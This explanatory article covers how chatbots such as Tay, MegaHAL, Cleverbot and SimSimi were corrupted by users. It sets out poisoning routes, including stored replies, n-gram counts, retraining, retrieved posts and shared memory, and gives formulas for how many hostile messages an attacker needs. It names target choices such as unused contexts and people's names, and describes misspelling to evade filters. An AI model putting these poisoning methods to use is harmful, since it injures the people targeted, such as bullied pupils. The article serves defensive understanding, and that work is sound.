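# Microsoft Tay and other chatbots corrupted by their users

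## How a chatbot can take up what its users say

Tay was a chatbot, a program that holds conversations in text. Microsoft opened it to the public on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages.

"Taught" can mean several different things in the usual short account that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist. Depending on the chatbot, a hostile message may affect only the person who typed it or change the answers that every later user gets. There are roughly five routes from a user's words to a chatbot's output. The program can repeat the words on request, store them and reuse them as a reply, adjust a statistical model after each message, or include the words in the text it works from when it composes an answer. The developer can also train a new version on them later. Products often combine two or three of these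 routes.

Suppose an attacker types "Left-handed people are thieves" to a chatbot, and the next day a stranger asks the same chatbot what left-handed people are like.

### Echoing and stored replies

Echoing needs only a simple rule. When an attacker writes "Repeat after me: left-handed people are thieves", the program copies whatever follows the colon. It stores nothing for later use, so its answers to other users don't change. On a social network, however, anyone can read the copied sentence under the chatbot's name, and a screenshot of it looks just like a screenshot of something the chatbot had learned. The operator may well want to delete the post and disable the command, but there is no learning to undo.

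Other chatbots store their users' lines in a table, where each row pairs a message with a reply that someone once gave to it. When a new message arrives, the program finds the most similar stored message and outputs the reply beside it. The table grows as people use the chatbot. For example, the chatbot asks the attacker "What are left-handed people like?", the attacker answers with the hostile sentence, and the program saves the pair. When the stranger asks the same question the next day, the program outputs the attacker's answer word for word. Anyone else who asks a similar enough question will get the same answer until somebody deletes the row.

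One row may be enough if nobody has asked about left-handed people before. A popular question already has many other rows, so the attacker may have to enter the new one again and again. The whole sentence sits in one place, so it is easy to delete once someone has found it. Finding it is harder, because each word is harmless by itself and a list of forbidden words would miss it.

### A statistical model that changes with every message

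Some programs store word statistics instead of whole replies. In the simplest version the program counts which words follow which, and builds new sentences by picking likely next words. Say that it has met the phrase "left-handed people are" five times, followed three times by "artistic" and twice by "rare". It estimates the probability of each next word as that word's count divided by the total, so "artistic" has a probability of 3/5. If the attacker now sends the hostile sentence $k$ times, the probability of "thieves" becomes

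$$P(\text{thieves}) = \frac{k}{k+5}$$

One message raises the chance that the program gives the attacker's reply to about 17%, and twenty messages raise it to 80%. If the program had already met the phrase 5,000 times, the same twenty messages would raise the chance to only 0.4%. How quickly an attacker can corrupt such a system therefore depends at least as much on how much material it already has on the subject, and on how many other people are typing, as on the attacker's effort.

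Unlike a stored reply, the damage also spreads to sentences that nobody typed. A model that looks back only two words, at "people are", can now complete "tall people are" with "thieves". An operator cannot fix this by deleting a single row. If the model is only a table of counts and there is a complete log, the operator could subtract the attacker's messages from the counts. In a neural network, each example slightly shifts a great many numbers, so there is no simple way to subtract it. The practical remedy is to restore a version saved before the attack, which also discards whatever the system has learned from well-meaning users since.

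When a chatbot updates a shared model from what a user says, the effect reaches everyone who shares the model and lasts until other input outweighs it or the operator restores an older copy. MegaHAL, a conversation program on the web since early 1997, worked this way. In *how megahal works*, Hutchens describes updating the model from the user's input as the last step of each exchange. Sharing the model is a design choice, however. The manual page *megahal(1) chat with megahal* describes a variant that saves its state in each user's own folder, where an attacker could spoil only a private copy.

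### Retraining on logs and ratings

Current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that generate text. Their behaviour depends on weights, the numbers inside the network that are set by training. Models are normally frozen, meaning that their weights do not change while people use them, so an attacker cannot alter the weights by typing messages. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the use of frozen models in most language-model agents (programs that carry out tasks as well as converse) to the cost and complexity of continual updates.

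The developer may still log the conversation and train the next version of the chatbot on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. The hostile sentence then becomes one line among a great many. If it gets through the developer's filters along with enough copies or similar sentences, the next version becomes somewhat more likely to produce it with any user.

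Users can also corrupt a chatbot through ratings. Many chatbots let users mark a reply as good or bad, and a developer can train the next version to produce more of what people marked as good. An attacker can get the chatbot to produce a sentence he wants it to repeat, then approve it from as many accounts as he can open. His ratings of the chatbot's own text then enter training, so a filter that examines only what users typed would not catch the attack.

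This route is slow. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the general practice as central updates by the provider every few weeks or months, with no change after individual conversations. An attacker's conversation therefore won't affect other users the next day, but it may affect them three months later. The effect lasts as long as that version stays in service. Deleting the conversation from the log after training has finished doesn't change the weights. The operator has to restore the earlier version and remove the bad data before training again.

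### Text in the context of a frozen model

A frozen model still responds to the text it is given. The Belfer Center's *Glossary of AI Terms* defines context as all the information a language model receives for a specific response, usually including the user's message and instructions, conversation history or retrieved documents. If an attacker types "Left-handed people are thieves" and then asks what a shopkeeper should do about left-handed customers, the hostile sentence is part of the context for the model's answer to that question and may influence it.

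In the simplest case, an attacker influences only his own conversation, and the influence ends when he opens a new one. The programmer Simon Willison compares a language model to a function with no stored state, which takes in the whole conversation so far and produces the next piece of text. He says each new chat begins from nothing and is independent of other people's chats. An explainer from the University of Sydney (2025) likewise calls a new session a clean sheet, but adds that products get around this by storing information about the user outside the model.

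Saved memories can prolong the effect. If the product has saved a memory such as "the user distrusts left-handed people", that note can also enter the context of his later chats. OpenAI says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT saved from it, and that the user should remove both to clear the information. A personal memory affects only the person it belongs to.

Many chatbots search the web or a social network before they answer. If an attacker has posted a sentence publicly, and the search returns that post when someone else asks a question, the attacker's words enter the chatbot's context for that person's conversation. This can keep happening for as long as the search can find the post. The remedy is to remove the post or exclude its source from the search.

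So a frozen model offers less protection than the name suggests. In *Memento-Skills*, a frozen model improves with use because the software around it writes lessons from past tasks into an external library and feeds them back as context. If many users shared a library like that, a hostile entry would reach everyone and stay until someone deleted it, much like a row in a table of stored replies.

### Online learning and batch retraining

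Online learning means changing a system's stored knowledge or parameters after each message or small batch, while the system is in use. The growing table of replies and the word counts that change with every message are both examples. Batch retraining means collecting data over a period, training a new version offline and releasing it as a unit. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates learning from a fixed batch with a cat door whose maker trains a cat detector once, installs it in a customer's home and never updates it except in extreme circumstances. With batch retraining, the maker would send out a new detector every so often.

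Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning*, set out the online cycle with a spam filter. In round $t$ the filter receives an email, classifies it using its current parameters $\mathbf{w}_t$, and then receives the correct answer. If its answer was wrong, or right by too small a margin, it adjusts its parameters to $\mathbf{w}_{t+1}$ before the next email arrives. The standard measure of success over $T$ rounds is regret:

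$$\text{regret} = L_{\text{learner}} - L_{\text{fixed}}$$

Here $L_{\text{learner}}$ is the learner's total penalty for its errors along the way. $L_{\text{fixed}}$ is the total penalty that the best single setting of the parameters would have received on the same emails, though nobody could have known which setting that was until the end. Low regret means that the learner did nearly as well as that setting.

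Both sums use whatever data arrived, and the formula includes no check that the data were supplied honestly. If attackers supply the "correct" answers, a learner with low regret has followed the attackers closely. In that sense, a corrupted online learner may be working as its designers intended.

Usage of these terms varies. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, applies "online training" to any model that its operator trains continuously "or at least frequently", which would include a chatbot retrained every night. The narrower sense is more useful for chatbots because it separates systems where a person could inspect an update before it reaches users from those where there is little time to do so.

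Retraining in batches does not by itself make a system robust to bad data. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) compared two models that predict what people will click on. One was updated incrementally each day, and the other was retrained from scratch each day on the previous week's data. The incremental model did better on several days, and the retrained one was more sensitive to corrupted data because it had only a week of history to dilute the bad data. The corruption discussed in the paper comes from system bugs and outages, and an attacker who adapts to the defences might have more success against either design. Still, the amount of old data behind an update matters, as it did in the word-count example.

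### Gated updates and rollback

Batch retraining does provide a pause between training and release. A gated update is a change to a model that reaches users only after filtering, testing or approval. Google's deployment guidance recommends comparing each new version with the previous one to catch a sudden drop in quality. It also recommends checking each version against a fixed threshold, because a model can get slightly worse with every release and still pass the first comparison each time. Operators can also release a new version to a small share of users first.

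A gate to catch the hostile sentence might be a few hundred questions about groups of people, with a rule that blocks any version whose answers are abusive. It would stop the bad version only if the questions covered left-handed people or were general enough to expose the problem. A gate that measured only factual accuracy or user satisfaction could let the bad version through.

Online learning fits badly with this kind of testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights. If the weights change, the approvals describe a model that is no longer running. For a chatbot that updates after every message, this happens with the first user. Some checking is still possible, since an operator can filter each message before the system learns from it. *Memento-Skills* runs an automatic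 test on each rewritten entry in its library and reverts the change if the test fails. But checking one small change is much weaker than examining the whole system, particularly when the harm builds up over many messages that each look harmless.

Rollback means returning a deployed system to an earlier saved version. Google lists this ability as a requirement for continuous training, in case a faulty job or corrupted input spoils the model. It works only if the operator has kept a copy from before the trouble and can tell when the trouble began. If an attack started on Monday and the operator notices on Thursday, Wednesday's copy is no use. Restoring old weights also doesn't help if a hostile sentence reached another user through a retrieved post, because the sentence was never in the weights.

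### Time to corruption and time to shutdown

Claims about how quickly users can corrupt a chatbot tend to confuse two measurements. Time to corruption measures the time from launch until the chatbot gives bad output that it picked up from other users. Time to shutdown measures the time from launch, or from a faulty update, until the operator withdraws the chatbot.

Suppose a chatbot with stored replies opens at 9 a.m. An attacker enters a sentence at 11 a.m., a stranger receives it at 1 p.m., and the company switches the chatbot off at 9 a.m. the next day. Time to corruption is four hours and time to shutdown is twenty-four. Time to shutdown depends on when people complained, whether a journalist noticed, who was on duty and how much embarrassment the company would tolerate. A company could take a chatbot that only echoes offline within an hour of launch, even though it was never corrupted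 in this sense. It could also leave a thoroughly corrupted one running for years if nobody with the power to stop it minded.

Press reports normally give only the time to shutdown, because a withdrawal is a public event that can be dated. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* is typical. It reports that Tay was offline within 24 hours, after trolls had "quickly corrupted" it, but doesn't give a figure for how long the corruption took. Measuring that would require a dated record of what users put in, a later output to somebody else, and some reason to think that the output came from that input and not from the developer's pre-launch training material. Operators may hold such records, but a news report of a shutdown does not contain them.

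## MegaHAL and Bot or Not?: learning from every message

Jason Hutchens wrote MegaHAL at the University of Western Australia and entered it in the 1998 Loebner contest, a yearly competition in which judges try to tell programs from people by talking to them. By then MegaHAL had been on the web for about a year, and hundreds of people talked to it every day. It learned from what they typed, and its published description mentions no step for checking messages first.

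### How MegaHAL builds a reply

As Hutchens and Alder explain in *Introducing MegaHAL* (1998), the program starts by splitting the user's message into symbols, which are the words and whatever separates them. "Cats sleep." becomes four symbols, because the space and the full stop count too. The program learns the separators along with the words, so if a user types two spaces after each full stop, MegaHAL will do the same.

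Next it looks for keywords. It throws away very common words such as "the" and "what" and swaps some others to suit a reply, so that "my" becomes "your". The remaining words are the keywords, and every candidate reply must contain at least one of them.

MegaHAL writes candidate replies using two Markov models, which are tables of how often each symbol has appeared next to a given run of symbols. One model predicts the symbol after a run of four, and the other predicts the symbol before it. Four symbols are usually two words and two separators, so each prediction usually depends on two words. If the keyword is "sister", the first model writes from "sister" to the end of the sentence, and the second fills in the beginning. MegaHAL can produce many hundreds of candidates a second this way.

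It then scores each candidate by how unexpected the keywords are in the places where they turn up. If a keyword $w$ has probability $P(w|s)$ after the symbols $s$, its score is

$$I(w|s) = -\log_2 P(w|s)$$

A keyword to which the model assigned a probability of 1/2 scores 1, and one with a probability of 1/64 scores 6. The program shows the user the highest-scoring candidate, which helps to keep the replies original. It then adds the user's message to both models.

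In Hutchens (1997), *MegaHAL v8*, a copy of the source code from a chat client, each symbol in a message adds one to that symbol's count in its context and one to the context's total. The update never lowers a count, and it skips messages with too few symbols, which in practice means messages of one or two words. The program also rejects any candidate reply identical to the message it is answering, so an attacker won't get his own sentence straight back, but another user can still receive it word for word.

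### What people typed

MegaHAL could learn a sentence and repeat it within a single exchange. One user told it that Roentgen discovered X-rays, then asked who had discovered them, and got his own sentence as the answer. Other people taught it to respond to sentences in French, Greek, Japanese, Hebrew and several other languages. One man was annoyed that the program had learned more about his personal life than he wanted.

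According to Hutchens and Alder, most users were satisfied with typing in rude words to see how MegaHAL responded. So hostile input needed no organised campaign and was what people did with a chatbot in 1997. If the web version had the same length rule as the surviving code, it would not have learned a lot of this abuse, because a lone swear word is too short, but it would have learned a full sentence of abuse.

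A clergyman spent hours teaching MegaHAL about the love of Jesus and kept getting blasphemous replies. The paper doesn't explain why, but MegaHAL's design may be the reason. It added his sentences to the same tables as everyone else's, so a reply could start with his words and end with another user's.

The blasphemy may not have come only from other users, though. Before launch, Hutchens had trained the program on film and television dialogue, popular quotations, encyclopaedia text and sentences he wrote. A user named Forrest was incensed when MegaHAL quoted the screenplay of *Forrest Gump* at him, and those lines almost certainly came from Hutchens's training material. Many users took offence at MegaHAL's replies, but that alone doesn't show how much of the offensive material came from other users. The paper doesn't record how long the program took to become corrupted, and it doesn't mention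 anyone taking it offline.

### How many hostile messages it takes

The counts do allow a calculation of how fast an attacker could work. As in the example about left-handed people, a word's probability is its count divided by the total for its context, the estimate that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter. If a model has seen a context $N$ times, and a particular word came next in $n$ of them, then $k$ hostile repetitions change that word's probability from $n/N$ to

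$$P = \frac{n+k}{N+k}$$

If MegaHAL has recorded "people are" 40 times, never followed by "thieves", ten hostile messages containing "people are thieves" raise the probability of "thieves" coming next from zero to 10/50, or 20%. If the model has never recorded the context, $N$ and $n$ are both zero, and a single message gives a probability of 1/1, or 100%.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of messages that an attacker needs to reach a target probability $p$:

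$$k = \frac{pN - n}{1-p}$$

To bring a word from zero to 50%, an attacker has to send $N$ messages, using the context as often as everyone before him combined. Reaching 90% takes nine times as many. With $N=40$, that means 40 and 360 messages, which one determined person could type in an afternoon. With $N=40{,}000$, it would take an organised group or a script.

Empty contexts are easy to find. Jurafsky and Martin print a table of word pairs from 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant information system in Berkeley. The table covers eight words chosen because they go together, including "want", "eat", "Chinese" and "food". Even so, half of the 64 possible pairs never occur. In a model that predicts each word from the previous two, one message could fully determine what follows any of these missing pairs. Changing what follows a common word is much harder. "Want" occurs 927 times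 in the same sentences, so in a model that uses only the previous word, an attacker would need 232 messages to give a hostile word a 20% chance of following it.

An attacker can control what follows the phrase "lunch spend" with one message, but no stranger is likely to trigger it. Contexts that nobody has used before usually go unused later too. The best targets are subjects that are new to the model and about to become popular, such as the name of somebody who has just appeared in the news.

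The formula gives the chance of a word at one step of one candidate reply, not the chance that a stranger sees it. MegaHAL writes hundreds of candidates, which helps the attacker. If 1% of candidates contain the hostile phrase, the chance that at least one of 300 contains it is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The program then has to choose that candidate, and a candidate's score depends only on the keywords from the stranger's message. If the stranger didn't mention thieves, the word "thieves" doesn't affect the score. If the stranger did mention them, repeating the hostile message can lower the score. After one hostile message "thieves" has a probability of 1/41 and scores about 5.4, but after ten it has a probability of 1/5 and scores only 2.3. The formula is therefore a better guide to how fast the model's statistics change than to how fast people would notice.

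### How later messages dilute the damage

The same arithmetic works in the other direction once the attacker leaves. If $b$ ordinary messages then use the context with some other word after it, the hostile word's probability falls to

$$P = \frac{n+k}{N+k+b}$$

In the example with "people are", 50 ordinary messages lower the probability of "thieves" from 20% to 10%, and 950 lower it to 1%. It never returns to zero, because nothing subtracts the attacker's ten messages. If he keeps sending them, the probability approaches his share of the messages that use the context. If one in five of those is hostile, it settles near 20%, whatever the starting counts.

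Only messages that use the same context dilute the corruption, so popular phrases recover quickly but obscure ones may stay corrupted for years.

A developer posting as "bitshepard" on the technology forum Hacker News described a chatbot that fits this pattern. It became "casually racist" a day or two after activation, and the logs pointed to one particularly vitriolic person as the source of its hostility towards Asians. The developer left the bot alone to see whether it would get past the racism. A few months later it was much less racist but still occasionally said something racist. The post is weak evidence because it doesn't explain how the bot worked or include any transcripts, but it does give a rough time to corruption, which the published accounts of MegaHAL do not.

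### Making a chatbot forget

Other operators wanted a quicker remedy than waiting. In 2004 a MegaHAL user asked on the program's mailing list how to edit its stored knowledge (its "brain") to remove certain things. Laurent F. (2004), in *MegaHal brain file format*, replied that he had been thinking about a function for forgetting things. He was worried about misspellings and other odd words, which accumulate in the tables just as abuse does. On another forum, Buffy_25, in *Clear brain Megahal*, asked how to restore the original brain of a bot that had started talking weirdly. Deleting and reinstalling the files hadn't erased what it had learned.

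A later version for chat channels had commands for most of these problems. *MegaHAL module for eggdrop* (Hutchens and Toledano, 2009) lists one command that removes the stored phrase closest to a given text and another that removes every phrase containing a given word. A third, called "lobotomy", backs up the current brain, which the owner can restore later, and starts a new one. The module also keeps the phrases it has learned in a file, so an operator can delete the bad ones and rebuild the brain from the rest, though someone has to read the file and recognise what is bad. Learned phrases can be removed this way from a table of counts but not from a neural network.

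The owner could also switch learning off. In *MegaHAL*, a rewrite he published years later, Hutchens calls this option "ignore" and offers it to people who want to chat without changing the brain. With learning off, the chatbot's tables are as fixed as the weights of a frozen model. These tools help an operator who has already noticed that something is wrong, but none of them tests an update before it reaches users.

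### Bot or Not?

Anthony Garvan's 2014 web game Bot or Not? matched each player with a random partner, and the player had to guess whether the partner was a person or a chatbot. The bot picked up phrases from its earlier conversations. By Garvan's account, the game became popular on Reddit, and when the excitement had died down, he tried it himself. He typed "Hi!", and the bot answered with a racial slur. The Washington Post retold his account in an article that NDTV carried in 2016, after Microsoft withdrew Tay.

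He read the comments about his game and found that some users had realized the bot would eventually reuse what people typed to it. He wrote that a "handful of people" had spammed it with "tons of racist messages".

Both quantities fit the counting argument. "Hi" must be one of the most common openings in a game like this, so if the bot chose its replies by frequency, a slur would have been up against a great many ordinary greetings. A few people could make it a likely reply only by sending a lot of messages. But Garvan doesn't say how many messages there were or how the bot chose a reply, and a single bad answer might have been bad luck. He also doesn't say when the spam was sent, so we don't know how long the corruption took, only that he noticed it after the rush of visitors was over.

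Garvan was able to keep the game by removing the slurs and changing it to mildly troll anyone who tried to put them back. The article describes this as at least a partial fix. It was a sensible repair for an attack that used recognisable words, but it would not have stopped a sentence like "Left-handed people are thieves", which contains no slur.

### ChatterBot: profanity without an attacker

A chatbot can become foul-mouthed without any hostile users. Gunther Cox's *Learning from chatterbot* (2014) describes a program that answers a message by finding the closest match in its past conversations. It had too few conversations at first, so Cox connected it to Cleverbot, a public chatbot, and let the two talk. After about ten exchanges the program began to reuse Cleverbot's lines, and eventually the two could hold an almost coherent conversation.

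Cox then added conversations from Twitter, and later called this a mistake. The program's replies were relevant, and it could discuss a television episode that had just been broadcast. But it often swore when the conversation turned to sport, politics or certain actors, and Cox compared the results to the chatter of the internet's worst trolls.

Nobody had aimed those tweets at the program, so $k$ in the formula was zero, but $n/N$ was already high because people on Twitter swear a lot when they talk about football or elections. The program matched messages by subject, so it swore on the subjects where its sources did. Banning abusive users, or trolling them back as Garvan did, would not have helped. Cox would have had to filter the tweets or get the conversations from somewhere else.

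## Cleverbot and SimSimi: large stores of users' replies

Cleverbot and SimSimi reply with stored lines that other users once typed. Cleverbot's operator filtered users' lines before the program could reuse them, and publicly described this process ten weeks before Microsoft launched Tay. SimSimi let anyone attach a reply to any word or name, and its developer eventually switched it off for whole countries.

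### How Cleverbot finds a reply

The British programmer Rollo Carpenter put Cleverbot online in 1996 under the name Jabberwacky and renamed it ten years later. According to the site's description, quoted in *Jabberwacky* (Rettberg, 2004), the program "stores everything everyone has ever said" and uses only what it has learned. Cleverbot reuses whole lines, while MegaHAL builds new sentences from word statistics.

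*Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning*, published on 15 January 2016 by Existor, the company that runs Cleverbot, explains the method with a program that starts out empty. A user types "hello", and the program saves it as a way to open a conversation. It has no other lines stored, so it replies "hello". The user then types "how are you?", which the program saves as a reply to "hello". Each row of the table therefore pairs a line from the program with a person's reply to it.

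Cleverbot chooses an answer by comparing the whole current conversation with its stored ones and looking for the largest overlap. Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* quotes Carpenter's example of "how are you?", which tens of thousands of people may have answered. The program picks whichever of their answers best fits the conversation so far. Another user whose conversation happens to resemble an attacker's is therefore more likely to get the attacker's answer.

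In 2006 Carpenter told The Register, in *Do Artificial Intelligence Chatbots look like their programmers?*, that the store held 11 million lines, up from 10 million three weeks earlier, a gain of about 48,000 a day. By January 2016 Existor was collecting 4 to 7 million interactions a day, roughly a hundred times as many.

### A filter between collecting and answering

On 2 December 2015 Cleverbot's unfiltered store held 1,565 million interactions, but the program could choose replies only from an active set of 320 million. The set was limited partly because searching more interactions takes more computing power, but Existor also mentions social and moral considerations. Its rules favoured longer, non-repetitive lines and conversations, and they "largely ban swearing and explicit sexual references".

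This is a gated update, because a line reaches other users only if it meets the rules for inclusion in the active set. An abusive message could stay in the unfiltered store for years without affecting anyone. MegaHAL learned from each message immediately, without such a stage.

Existor's conflicting figures make it hard to tell how strict the rules were. The company says that 6.5% of the unfiltered data was also in the active set, which would be about 102 million rows. It explains that much of the active data dated from before it began keeping everything. But it also gives a combined total of 1,587 million rows, which would require the two sets to share 298 million, or 19% of the unfiltered data. The rules therefore let through either about one row in fifteen or about one in five. Neither figure separates the rows rejected for bad language from those rejected for being short or repetitive.

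Existor doesn't say how long a new line waited before Cleverbot could use it. In the "hello" example there is no wait, but that example leaves out the filter. Greek is better evidence, because Cleverbot could not fully handle Greek letters until late 2014 and then learned the language almost from nothing. By October 2015 the active set had nearly 40,000 rows in Greek, so some new lines came into use within about a year. The whole active set grew from 279 million rows in October to 320 million on 2 December, though some of the added rows may have been old.

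This evidence is consistent with a delay of either five minutes or five months. The difference matters for security because only a long delay would have given Existor time to notice an attack and remove the attacker's lines.

### What the filter could miss

Much of the filtering matched text against lists that people at Existor had compiled by hand, and the company says its English lists were more complete than its lists for most other languages. English speakers were a minority of the users by then. Among people who chose a language for speech recognition in September 2015, 28.7% chose English and 28.6% chose Spanish, followed by German, Italian and Romanian. Over half of the conversations may therefore have been in languages with less complete lists.

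The word "largely" implies that some swearing got through even in English. Existor published no count of offensive replies in any language, so the weakness outside English is an inference from how the company built the lists.

Longer lists would also have missed abuse split between a question and its answer. Suppose Cleverbot asks "Are left-handed people thieves?" and the attacker answers "Yes, obviously." That reply would be harmless after most questions, so a filter would have to process the question and answer together to detect the abuse. Existor describes no such check.

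The company behind the bot had rules against other programs talking to Cleverbot or teaching it. The rules made it harder for an attacker to plant lines in bulk with a script, but they didn't stop a crowd of people from typing lines in by hand.

### SimSimi's "teach" function

The South Korean company ISMaker launched SimSimi, a chatbot with a round yellow mascot, in 2002. The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) explains that users teach SimSimi new sentences through a form, where they enter a message and the reply it should give when somebody else types that message. It doesn't learn automatically from conversation. *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (Chin, Baek and colleagues, 2025) adds that when SimSimi has no answer, it asks the user to supply one. The new pair goes into the main database, which by then held more than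 115 million pairs.

This makes a targeted attack much easier than it was on Cleverbot. Going by Existor's example, a Cleverbot user could attach a reply only to a line the program had just produced, whereas a SimSimi user chooses both the message and the reply. He can pick a message nobody has taught before, such as a classmate's full name, so that his reply is the only one stored for it. Unlike most of MegaHAL's empty contexts, this one is likely to be used, because many people type their own names.

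### Thailand, 2012

SimSimi could not chat in Thai at first but could do so quite well within a few weeks, according to Fierce Network's *Thai chatbot opens defamation debate*. Its early Thai users were also keen to teach it profanity and politics. The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot* reports that SimSimi often made offensive remarks when people mentioned certain names, particularly politicians' names. Thailand's technology minister threatened to prosecute users who posted libellous replies online, even if SimSimi had generated them.

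The developer first tried a filter, and PRI (2012) reported that by 3 February 2012 it had agreed to take a list of Thai swear words and erase them. Under continued pressure, the developer withdrew Thai altogether, and SimSimi answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response". The BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* later called this a ban, but according to Fierce Network, the developer chose to withdraw the language. People who asked in English about the then prime minister or her brother still got insults.

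SimSimi sold access to its chat engine, so bad replies in its database could also appear in other companies' products. In November 2012 Apple removed Boyfriend Maker, a dating game rated for ages 4 and over, from its store over references to violent sexual acts and paedophilia. The game used SimSimi's engine, which may have been the source of those references.

Microsoft already knew SimSimi well when it released Tay in 2016. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) says that SimSimi was a benchmark for the first version of XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, and inspired how the team designed and deployed it. That version dates from 2014, two years after the trouble in Thailand.

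### Ireland, 2017

In March 2017 SimSimi became the most downloaded app in the Republic of Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*. Schoolchildren typed in their own names and read what others had taught it to say about them. A Dublin teacher told the BBC (*SimSimi*) that pupils were being called too fat or too ugly, and that some replies contained personal details that only people who knew the pupils could have written. Users did not need an account, as Newstalk's *SimSimi* (2017) notes, so the children could not find out who had written the replies.

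The same BBC report contains a rare estimate of how quickly users corrupted the app's replies. The teacher's 15-year-old son said that a friend at first found only inside jokes under his name, but "within a couple of days" there was something mean every time he looked. This is one boy's recollection about a single name, but it is closer to a measure of the time to corruption than anything in the reports from Thailand, which give only the few weeks in which the app was popular.

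The developer suspended the app in the Republic of Ireland on 29 March, according to The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017). The app then answered every message from Irish users with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while." A campaigner told the BBC that the suspension followed five days of campaigning and a petition with 5,000 signatures. SimSimi had been running for 15 years by then, so the timing of the shutdown depended on when Irish parents and pupils noticed the app and had little to do with how quickly its replies became abusive.

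The suspension blocked users by country, so children in Northern Ireland could still download the app. Police in County Down said they had used it for only two minutes before getting a nasty surprise.

SimSimi already had some safety features before the suspension. Its settings included a switch for "bad words", which Newstalk's reporter tried the day before. The Irish internet safety service Webwise describes the switch and an option to flag a reply as sexually explicit, vulgar or violent, or cyberbullying. Like other word filters, the switch did little to stop replies such as "everyone thinks you're ugly".

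Users could flag a reply only after reading it, and the process was slow. TheJournal.ie (2017) reports that one mother found vile comments under her teenage daughter's name and complained to the company, which told her to wait 15 days for action. She said her complaint did not get all of them removed. Deleting the app from her daughter's phone would have left the comments in the database for everyone else. Users could delete some pairs themselves, but after a limited number, each deletion cost a dollar.

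### Brazil, 2018, and the controls since

The developer suspended SimSimi in Brazil in April 2018, after people there accused the chatbot of sending sexual language, bullying and death threats. The app was popular with Brazilian children. The developer called the suspension inevitable and said SimSimi had had "a significant negative social impact" in the country, at least over the previous few days. By April 2026 SimSimi was back in the Brazilian App Store with an age rating of 18.

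According to SimSimi's current App Store page, people manually taught the chatbot every word of its replies. Users can report any reply, and the company says it tries to act quickly against the account that created it. The app has a content policy and an age limit, which the company justifies by saying that "perfect safety cannot be guaranteed". Besides the shared SimSimi that anybody can teach, the company offers personal ones, each managed by a single owner. The page gives no dates for these measures, so it is unclear which of them were responses to events in Ireland or Brazil.

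Word filters remained a weak point because users could get past them by misspelling words on purpose. In 2024 *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* reported this problem in an analysis of 6,254,261 pairs of messages and replies from SimSimi's logs. The researchers trained a detector on chat text with random parts hidden, so that it would depend less on the exact spelling of any one word. It outperformed existing models at detecting offensive language.

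### The same kind of memory under different control

Cleverbot and SimSimi both keep a shared table of human replies, but they differ in who decides what goes into it. Cleverbot's users supplied lines while chatting, and Existor used rules to select which ones the program could use. SimSimi's users added replies to the table directly, and in Ireland, finding the offensive ones was left largely to the people they insulted.

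A chatbot that users teach directly can still check what they teach it before accepting it. *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* describes Safebot, a research program that also asks users for replies it lacks. When a user says that a reply is inappropriate, Safebot adds it to a second dataset of malicious replies, which it is meant to use to refuse similar lessons later. That dataset starts out empty, however, so somebody has to receive the first offensive replies and object to them.

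A chatbot can stay online for many years and still give offensive replies. When The Next Web tried SimSimi in November 2016, most of what it said was extremely rude or even racist. The article compared it with Tay and noted that SimSimi was "still going strong" after 14 years. Cleverbot has lasted even longer. Its filter may well have helped limit offensive replies, but its age isn't evidence of that without a measurement of what it says.

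SimSimi also gave some good replies. Chin and colleagues examined the replies it gave between 2016 and 2021 to English-speaking users who wrote about feeling depressed. They classed 2,417 of 3,108 replies, or 78%, as therapeutic, a category that includes empathy, attentive listening and open-ended questions. The sample covers a single subject in five countries, and the study wasn't designed to measure abuse. But the result is consistent with a table of replies going bad one row at a time, so that the same chatbot could comfort a stranger who typed "I'm sad" and insult a child who typed his own name.

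## Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft never published a description of how Tay turned users' words into replies, although Existor had published one for Cleverbot. Outsiders know about Tay only from its website, screenshots, press reports and one apology.

### What Microsoft said it had built

Microsoft's research and Bing search teams built Tay to "experiment with and conduct research on conversational understanding", according to website text quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016). They aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24, whom they considered the main users of mobile chat services, and made it write like a 19-year-old woman, with slang and many emoji. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. On launch day The Next Web (2016) reported that users could also ask it to tell jokes and stories, play games, read horoscopes and comment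 on photos. Fast Co.Design says Tay described a selfie of Lili Cheng, the 51-year-old director of the lab that developed it, as the "cougar in the room".

Tay's initial material came mainly from anonymised public data, which the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", according to the website text in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. A staff that included improvisational comedians wrote additional material. Microsoft didn't say which public data it had used, and Vanian (2016) noted in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* that it gave no details of the AI techniques either.

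The website also promised that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", a line almost every news report repeated. Many left out the rest of the sentence, which said that this would make the experience more personalised. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* explains that Tay could keep a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status in a profile the user could delete. Like other personal memories, such a profile would not pass one user's abuse on to other users.

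According to the extract on Product Hunt, Microsoft also reserved the right to keep anonymised conversations for up to a year "to help improve the service". That would have let Microsoft retrain Tay in batches on what users typed. The published text neither describes nor rules out a shared model that changed after every message, and people still dispute whether Tay had one.

### XiaoIce and the tests before launch

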